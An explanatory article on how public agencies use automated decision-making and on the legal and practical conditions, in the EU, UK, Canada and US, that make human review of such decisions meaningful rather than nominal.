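# Staff ability to explain automated decisions in public agencies, and how to keep human review meaningful

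## Automated decisions in public agencies and the people who review them

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as benefit awards, tax assessments, visa refusals and traffic fines. Agencies have worked this way since the 1960s, and much of the software they use does not involve artificial intelligence. Some of it applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and some is machine-learned, meaning that the software derived a scoring pattern from past cases. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, counts both kinds as automated decision-making, from decision trees to chatbots built on large language models. Staff who work with either kind think of it simply as "the system", and both kinds can be wrong.

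In many agencies, a staff member formally makes the final decision. This reviewer is meant to check the system's output and can, at least on paper, change it. An override is a decision to depart from the output. Review counts as meaningful human intervention when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result, though the law has its own tests for this. Nominal review exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

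### Deciding, recommending and selecting

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without a human judging the case. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, awards child benefit this way. It automates only matters that it considers indisputable and does not use machine learning for them, so the decisions follow fixed rules. Each decision comes with a notice that it was automated and directions for asking about it and appealing. The software can also refuse benefits, such as social assistance for someone who has not sent in bank statements.

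A recommendation is a score, category or proposed outcome that software gives to a member of staff, who formally makes the decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got, and client advisers had the authority to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but does not say whether the algorithm used fixed rules or machine learning.

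Other systems only pick out cases for checking. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learned model over requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, high-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews all the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see a risk rating or learn that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests, partly to guard against human bias.

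The DWP states that a human always makes the decision. This is true for the referred requests, but in the same record the DWP compares their payment times with those of requests "approved automatically", so some claimants do get an automated decision, though a favourable one. The selection software helps determine which claimants have their requests reviewed by a person, although it does not decide any claim itself.

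Large agencies often combine these arrangements. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that arrive each year. Fraud-risk rules select the remaining returns for officials to handle.

The distinction between a decision and a recommendation is also less clear than it looks. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out that most tools said to make decisions produce recommendations, which staff may use or ignore, and that the outcomes are no less consequential. The EDPS considers a process to be in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and it wants agencies whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that their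 process is automated. This habit is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Experiments have to establish how strong the bias is in practice.

### From judging cases to maintaining systems

The reviewer's position is left over from an older arrangement. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace its origins at the Dutch agency for student grants. Before computers, officials there judged each application themselves. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They had enormous leeway. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis call this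 a street-level bureaucracy, after the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A template for the decision letter requires fixed categories of outcome, which require a standard assessment, which in turn requires a fixed set of data. By the early 1980s the officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. In this screen-level bureaucracy, they still formally assessed applications, but in practice "they merely pressed a button". Nominal review is therefore at least forty years old and arose without AI.

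A 1986 statute then specified the assessment in minute detail. Clerks typed in forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996, applicants increasingly supplied their data electronically, and the clerks began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody routinely handles individual cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage production, or answer questions and objections.

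The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances of an offence. After that, cameras and a central collection agency issued fixed fines without human involvement, and the agency's staff did technical administration that required no legal judgment. Previously, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if there was convincing evidence that a traffic sign had been missing. The new law ruled that out, and the new organisation had nobody equipped to do it.

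Much of the discretion in these decisions moved to the designers and legal specialists who turn statutes into code and must choose a definition for every vague term. The student grants agency, for example, coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the code affects everyone the code covers, not only the cases that one official handles.

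There are good reasons to automate decisions. An expert system is not influenced by whether an applicant came by car, for example. Research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude in a footnote that screen-level bureaucracy, where a human is only partly in charge, may be worse from a constitutional point of view than either street-level or system-level bureaucracy. Human review today is a similar arrangement.

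Their account covers large "decision-making factories" with a detailed legal framework, and they made no claim about teaching, nursing or policing. Later research has confirmed it only in part. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar that found front-line staff kept room for interpretation, though it was now hidden. They add that staff in legally complex areas can still steer an outcome through the data they enter. An auditor who looks only at overrides would miss this discretion.

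### Three questions behind one explanation

Suppose an agency refuses someone a benefit because her savings exceed a legal limit of €10,000. Staff may have to answer three separate questions about the refusal.

- *What did the system do?* It read a balance of €12,000 from a bank record, compared it with the limit and produced a refusal.
- *What legal ground does the outcome rest on?* The provision that excludes people with savings above the limit.
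- *Why does that ground apply to this person?* Because the money is hers. But perhaps €5,000 of it belongs to her mother, who shares the account. Then the software has compared two numbers correctly, the provision is real, and the refusal may still be wrong.

Tajouri and colleagues draw a related distinction between explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. Their running example is a machine-learned credit score, with higher numbers meaning higher risk. A method called SHAP splits the score into contributions. It starts from the model's average output of 0.4, adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 is above the lender's threshold, so the applicant gets no loan. This breakdown explains reasonably well what the system did, but not whether anyone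 may refuse her because of her low income, which in a public agency is a question of law.

Even an explanation of what machine-learned software did may be approximate. Some methods explain a decision by fitting a simpler model to the software's behaviour around that case, so the explanation describes the simpler model. By contrast, staff can in principle trace the exact steps of a fixed-rule program, provided someone has kept the rules and data in readable form.

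Administrative law focuses on the legal grounds for a decision and how they apply to the facts. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes a "principle of motivation", which requires an administration to justify both. Staff also need to know what the system did, or they will not find errors such as a misread bank record. Explanation capacity, the ability of an agency's staff to say truthfully why an outcome came about and on what legal ground, therefore requires knowing the legal ground, how it applies to the facts, and what the system did. However, Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that telling one person why she was denied a benefit may reveal nothing about biased data or a private vendor's influence.

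### Why agencies owe reasons

A benefit claimant usually has only one agency to deal with, whereas a customer turned away by one shop can try another. The agency exercises power over her that a legislature gave it, and its reasons for a decision help her and others keep that power in check. If it refuses her claim without giving reasons, she has to guess what to dispute. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, on the duty to give reasons in EU law, describes the duty's purpose as enabling individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them.

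A broader argument concerns administrative legitimacy, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines as the state's lasting claim to govern "through rules and reasons". Accurate software alone cannot sustain that claim. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that legitimacy depends on a chain of responsibility from the individual official up to elected representatives. Every link must be a human being, because discipline and reward work only on someone who can feel their effect. They warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between software and organisation, and insist that these result from design choices and can be avoided.

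Bovens and Zouridis were less hopeful about the individual case. They wrote that accountability for each decision is no longer feasible in a large welfare state, and looked instead to public access to the decision trees, supervision of the software, hardship clauses and customer panels. Publishing the decision tree would show the woman with the joint account which rule the system applied to her, but not whether her mother's money counts. By including hardship clauses, Bovens and Zouridis partly concede this point, since somebody has to consider the circumstances that the code leaves out.

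### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person overseeing an AI system to reduce its risks.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button does not work, or if the workplace ignores their objections by default. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what interventions exist and what would follow from them. *Self-control* means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, may be unable to do. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk rather than, for example, to hit a target.

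On their account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent an error was therefore not morally responsible for preventing it, even if they signed the file.

Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, not experiment. They deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things, so the list doesn't specify how many minutes a case requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the list and adds principles of job design, and the EDPS extends it to systems without AI. The original wording is a better checklist than the EDPS version, which replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. This change nearly repeats causal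 power and omits mind-wandering, although the EDPS discusses fatigue and vigilance elsewhere.

The conditions translate into five practical needs that an agency can meet or leave unmet: power, time, attention, reasons and skill. Power is the authority and practical means to change a result without being punished for it. Time is listed separately because hurry damages the rest; Sterz and colleagues note that it undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, even causal power. Attention is the self-control to keep checking outputs late in the day, after a long run of correct ones. Reasons are what the reviewer needs to judge an output and defend the result. Skill is the ability to decide the case at all, which can be lost through lack of practice (skill decay). An agency cannot directly give reviewers good intentions, but it shapes their intentions through targets, workloads and its treatment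 of staff who override outputs.

### An invented benefits office

These needs compete for the same staff hours. A hypothetical benefits office, for example, handles 120,000 applications a year. Its automated system refuses 30% of them (36,000). It decides 5% of all applications wrongly (6,000), counting both wrong awards and wrong refusals. The office has 20 reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for review, or 30,000 hours in total. A full review takes 40 minutes, so they can review 45,000 applications a year, or 37.5% of the total.

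Figures from real benefit systems can be compared only loosely with the 5%. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports an estimated overpayment rate of 9.7% for Universal Credit in 2024–25, and found that 20% of the claims checked in a targeted review programme were incorrect. The overpayment rate is a share of spending and includes fraud, and neither figure separates software mistakes from other errors.

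The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change, and the detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that they notice and correct. Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical office change 1,800 outputs in a year, of which 1,500 were wrong and 300 were right. Their override rate is 1.5% and their detection rate is 25%. If all 1,800 had been right, the override rate would still be 1.5%, but the detection rate would be zero.

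The office can count overrides from its own files but not detections, because it does not know which 6,000 outcomes are wrong. To estimate the detection rate, it can place seeded errors, which are outputs it knows to be wrong, among a reviewer's cases and stop them before they affect anyone. It can also have staff decide some applications without seeing the system's output, then investigate the cases where their decision differs from that output.

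## What the law counts as meaningful human intervention

None of the main rules in the EU, the UK, Canada or the US sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a reviewer who misses three in four wrong outputs can still satisfy the law. Most of the rules concern whether the reviewer could change the outcome and properly considered it. Some apply regardless of who made the decision. Others apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, so an agency can avoid them by adding a reviewer.

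### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them, as a benefit refusal does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers both fixed-rule and machine-learned software. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar rule for the police.

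When an automated decision is allowed under the contract or consent exception, Article 22 itself guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely instead on a statute that authorises the automation. That statute must provide suitable safeguards, but whether a claimant has a right to a human reviewer depends on what the legislature wrote.

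The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has issued guidelines on when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

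In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score that SCHUFA had calculated by statistical methods. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection: the lender generally cannot explain the score, and the agency that can explain it would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. (A later ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerns what such an explanation must contain.)

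After SCHUFA, an official's signature on a decision does not settle whether it was automated. The case involved two separate organisations, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an office that both produces a score and acts on it. The Court also did not say how much reliance is too much. If reviewers follow a system's recommendations in 98% of cases, they may be drawing strongly on them, or they may be checking them carefully and finding them right.

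In an earlier Dutch case, a private company, Uber, failed the test. It had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialist team had examined the cases and that two employees had to agree before any deactivation. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than a purely symbolic act, partly because it had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Uber had to prove that the review was real, and requiring two employees to agree was not enough.

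### The Dutch regulator's factors

The most detailed account of the test comes from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance has four parts, on people, technology, process and governance. The AP's consultation version, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), has the same four parts and works through them with examples. The AP calls it a tool and not a checklist, so it has no passing score.

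**People.** Reviewers should be able to consider relevant facts beyond those the software used. The AP warns that if they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. Software might flag an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or misinterpret an empty address field when the person's address is secret for their protection. Reviewers also need discretion, which the AP admits is hard to define. One of its purposes is to restore the nuance that developers lost when they turned policy into code.

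A competent reviewer needs to know how to make the decision and have at least a general understanding of how the software reaches its results. A reviewer without that understanding would have to redo the whole assessment. The AP accepts that one person may not be able to master both kinds of knowledge, for example in medicine, and suggests that those who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the software.

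The more a person has to adapt to the software, the more automated the decision becomes. A screen that offers only "yes" or "no" may rule out a solution that staff could once have arranged. Showing a risk score in red suggests guilt. A score of 0.5 means little if nobody explains what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. If a list is sorted alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer. The AP suggests keeping the work from becoming routine by giving reviewers some cases to decide without the software and by including in their queue people the software did not select.

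**Process.** Review tends to be less meaningful if the reviewer sees only a finished output, especially one whose origin is unclear, although a thorough analysis at that stage can still count as meaningful. The AP sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats time pressure and daily targets as warning signs. It also considers whether reviewers can use their formal authority in practice. In one of its examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to correct the system.

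**Governance.** The organisation, not the individual reviewer, remains responsible for the outcome. It should record in its data protection impact assessment where people are involved and to what degree, and train reviewers to recognise when an output is likely to be wrong. The AP cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt the software's results uncritically. The AP also recommends monitoring, for instance of how often reviewers reject an output, but cautions that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the software.

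The AP does not assume that more human judgment is always better. It notes that removing people's biases can be a reason to use software. It also thinks fixed-rule software is generally easier to review than machine-learned software. The guidance does not bind the courts, but an agency in the Netherlands can expect the regulator to ask these questions. The EDPS discusses similar issues in its paper on human oversight, but says the paper offers no legal interpretation.

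### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, by contrast, imposes duties even when a person makes the final decision. These duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, including many that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and many used in policing, migration and asylum.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider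 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers decisions that officials make with the help of AI output, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover.

Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act, but the Act is not limited to machine learning. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI for which inspection bodies may need approval. An agency's elaborate rule-based system may therefore be covered.

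The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including benefits. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. However, if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management.

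The start date of the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is unclear. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that defines "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then, and that its older systems have until 2030. A claimant could answer that the legislature would have postponed Article 86 too if it had meant to delay the right. Until a court decides, an agency would be unwise to rely on either reading.

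One duty that already applies became weaker. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The United Kingdom

In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. UK law now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health data in disability benefit claims. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

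A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance was still a draft in its version of 31 March 2026, so an agency should check for a final text before relying on the wording. The reviewer, according to the ICO, should:

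- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The hypothetical benefits office can fully review 45,000 of its 120,000 applications a year, so the other 75,000 decisions would be solely automated, however good the sample was.

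The involvement must also come before the agency applies the decision, and the agency should keep a record of it. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count. The Dutch clerks who entered student grant applications after 1986 would therefore not have been reviewers in the ICO's sense.

The draft leaves open whether fixed-rule software makes decisions when it refuses people benefits. In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information in some way, not if it just applies a rule that a person has already set. Its example of applying a set rule is a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. If software refuses a benefit because of a savings limit, an agency might say that the legislature made the decision and the software applied it. But the ICO gives the refusal of a benefit as an example of a decision with legal effect,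 and, as with the joint account, the facts may need judging before the rule can apply. The same refusal would fall more clearly within the EU's Article 22, since the AP expressly includes rule-based software.

If a reviewer's involvement passes the ICO's test, Articles 22A to 22D no longer apply to the decision, but public law still does. The *Tameside* duty, named after a House of Lords case, requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need, including when officials make the decision themselves. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to justify a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from, or whether they were relevant and of good quality. A decision made by a human could therefore still be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary or score without any idea of how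 reliable it was.

*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places the duty within the courts' review of whether a decision was rational, and judges usually let the authority decide how much to inquire unless its choice was unreasonable. A claimant also has to find out that software was involved. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two AI tools that help asylum caseworkers, one that summarises cases and one that searches policy documents. It criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions, and the inadequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering the process. This is an opinion published by a campaign group, not a judgment, but it shows where a challenge might start when a person formally makes the decision.

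The law may change again. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has put public sector automated decision-making on its latest programme of work.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including rule-based systems. Before using such a system, a department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The department must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the outcome. The directive is less specific than the Dutch or British guidance about what the person making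 the final decision has to do.

Compliance with the directive is hard to judge from outside government. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University launched a register of more than 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, far more than the number of impact assessments departments had published. The gap suggests that compliance is incomplete, but it does not show by how much, because the directive does not cover every tool in the register.

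The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to tell federal agencies how to manage AI. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the memorandum imposes minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, adequate staff training, and a chance for affected people to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the requirements. Each agency also classifies its own tools, so readers can't tell from a published list of high-impact systems whether the agency left out tools that belong on it.

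| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the person may demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, by either kind of software | Change the decision, with authority and competence, after considering all relevant data | No such decision without a contract, law or consent that allows it; human intervention and a chance to contest (if a statute allows the automation, the safeguards it provides) | In force since 2018 |
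| EU: AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Use of a high-risk AI system, even if a person decides | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 formally applies, with disputed reach; Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027; older public-sector systems by August 2030 |
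| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Influence and alter the outcome before it takes effect, with suitable training (draft guidance) | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| UK: *Tameside* duty | Any decision by a public authority | Take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed | Judicial review | In force |
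| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software that makes or assists a federal administrative decision | Make the final decision, at the two higher impact levels | An explanation and information on how to challenge the decision | In force |
| US: Memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | Oversee the system, with adequate training | An appeal; the public can give feedback | In force; agencies can waive requirements |

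### Why adding a nominal reviewer can pay

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR and M-25-21 in the US, an agency has fewer duties if a person is sufficiently involved. This makes sense when the involvement is real, because the reviewer then protects people directly. But it also rewards an agency for making the involvement look real, which is much easier.

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office has staff look at all 36,000 refusals a year. Full reviews of 40 minutes each would take 24,000 hours, while one-minute glances would take 600. If a glance passes as human involvement, the office saves 23,400 hours and treats its refusals as human decisions. In the UK, claimants would then lose their rights under Article 22C, although they would keep any ordinary right of appeal. A claimant would struggle to find out which review her case received, because both produce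 a file with an official's name on it.

The word "meaningful" is supposed to prevent this, and in the Uber case it worked, but only after the drivers went to court and appealed. Records like those the ICO recommends would make a false claim of review easier to expose, provided they show what the reviewer looked at, not just that someone pressed a button.

In the Netherlands, whether a public body needs specific legislation to use risk-selection software, which picks out people for checks, can depend on human review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may use such software without specific legislation if they first examine and deal with the risk of discrimination and then have the selected cases assessed with meaningful human intervention. The advice was contentious enough to reach parliament, and the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025)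 records questions about risk profiling without specific legislation.

The condition is not easy to meet. In its response to the regulator, the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, says one of the regulator's concerns about its selection tools was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration could not yet prove that it did. An outsider cannot tell these two failures apart. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) also specified in a letter that significant effects may begin only after the intervention, and that selection must not automatically have other significant effects. An agency would not meet this standard if it froze payments as soon as the software flagged someone and had a reviewer examine the case only afterwards.

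In the United States, the dispute is over the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) decision not to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement as high-impact. The department argues that a person reviews the output before anyone acts, so the output is not the principal basis for the action. One of these tools is a surveillance tower that uses image recognition to detect people near the border and alert agents. Froude quotes the department's explanation that the tower's AI only signals that something it has learned to recognise is there. This argument has some merit, because an agent can usually see whether a detected object is a person, which is much easier than working out whether a risk score is fair.

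Froude, an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, calls the department's reasoning a loophole. The tower selects what to flag and what to ignore, and officers cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed agents go. Froude also argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. That argument is too broad, because it would disqualify every reviewer who sees a recommendation before deciding. The narrower point about the towers is stronger. The memorandum refers to *a* principal basis, so an output can qualify without being the only basis for sending agents somewhere. DHS, by Froude's account, reasoned that it did not fully rely on the outputs, which does not rule this out. The agent's check also comes after the agents have been sent, when the encounter may already have affected someone's rights.

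The AI Act similarly lets a provider treat a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk if the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The Act limits this exception by treating any listed system that profiles people as high-risk, whatever the provider thinks of its influence.

A department cannot escape Canada's directive by having an official sign the software's result. But at the two higher impact levels, a person must make the final decision, so a department that wants the speed of automation has a reason to appoint someone who will agree with the software.

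## Deciding which decisions should keep a human reviewer

An agency has to decide which decisions need a human reviewer before it works out how reviewers should do their job. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Ozer and Hirsch complain that many US state leaders plan how to introduce an AI system before deciding whether to use one at all. Whether to use a system and which decisions need a reviewer are connected questions, because an agency may accept a doubtful system on the assumption that a reviewer will catch its mistakes.

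### What a person adds

The usual arguments for keeping a reviewer require very different amounts of human work, from involving a person in every case to involving one only somewhere in the process.

Unusual cases are one candidate for human review, because software handles the circumstances that its designers or its training data anticipated. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. The software had gathered its information from the web and flagged her in error. Huq does not specify whether it used machine learning or fixed rules. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into it.

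Taylor needed a person to review her case, but not every case necessarily needs one. An agency can't always tell beforehand which cases are unusual. Sometimes the data contain a hint, such as a second name on a bank account, and the software can send that case to a reviewer. Otherwise the claimant may be the only one who knows her case is unusual, and she has to be able to reach a person who will listen.

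Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that listening to claimants would often help, because many benefit laws list exactly which facts count and anything else a claimant says is irrelevant. But what a claimant says may still help establish the facts that do count. Even with a rule as clear-cut as a savings limit, somebody has to find out whose money is in a joint account.

The need for a human reviewer is stronger when a decision involves discretion. If a law has a hardship clause, the decision consists of weighing the claimant's circumstances, so a person has to do it in every such case. Huq rejects mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. That objection doesn't apply to a hardship clause, because a claimant who invokes one can expect the agency to consider her hardship, even though she may have no right to a favourable answer.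 Huq also accepts that machine learning is unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, so there is less disagreement here than the article's title suggests.

Another argument for keeping a reviewer is that claimants and courts can ask a person for reasons, and superiors can hold a person to account. Schmitz and Bryson's chain of responsibility depends on this. However, that person need not have reviewed the case in advance. An agency could name an official who answers for the software and keep staff who can reconstruct any outcome on request. Those staff would help a claimant more than a reviewer who signed the refusal after a one-minute glance and has no reasons of their own to give.

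Staff who handle cases also notice when results stop making sense. An agency where nobody decides cases any more may learn of a fault only from complaints or a lawsuit. To prevent this, some staff must regularly decide real cases, but these can be a small share of the total.

A less familiar reason to keep a human reviewer is that review can limit how often an agency uses its power. Automation lowers the cost of each use, and Huq notes that a compulsory human step adds friction. An agency that can issue debt notices for almost nothing may issue far more of them, on weaker grounds, than one that has to pay an official to read each file. Huq considers this friction desirable only for some activities, and gives the example of armed drones. Where friction is desirable, the human step works only if it applies to every case.

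### Green's argument against human oversight policies

All these arguments assume that reviewers can do what agencies ask of them, which Green (2022) disputes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

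Green argues that agencies adopt predictive software because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. Most of the studies Green reviews found that people cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones and that their overrides tend to make results worse. In one exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a predictive model's errors.

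Green argues that requiring review makes matters worse if reviewers cannot catch the errors, because it gives officials and the public a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, but it let judges consider the score in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the court's worries remain. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that it does not trust without frequent overrides, or that ignores something the decision requires.

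Finally, review moves blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after machine-learned facial recognition software falsely matched him. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not made the decision to buy the software.

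Green does not want to leave the software unsupervised, and proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the system before using it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, Green would ban outright. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the system is, given the stakes:

- If the decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, software can make most or all of the decisions. Too much human involvement could make them worse.
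- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the two mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the software improves their decisions.

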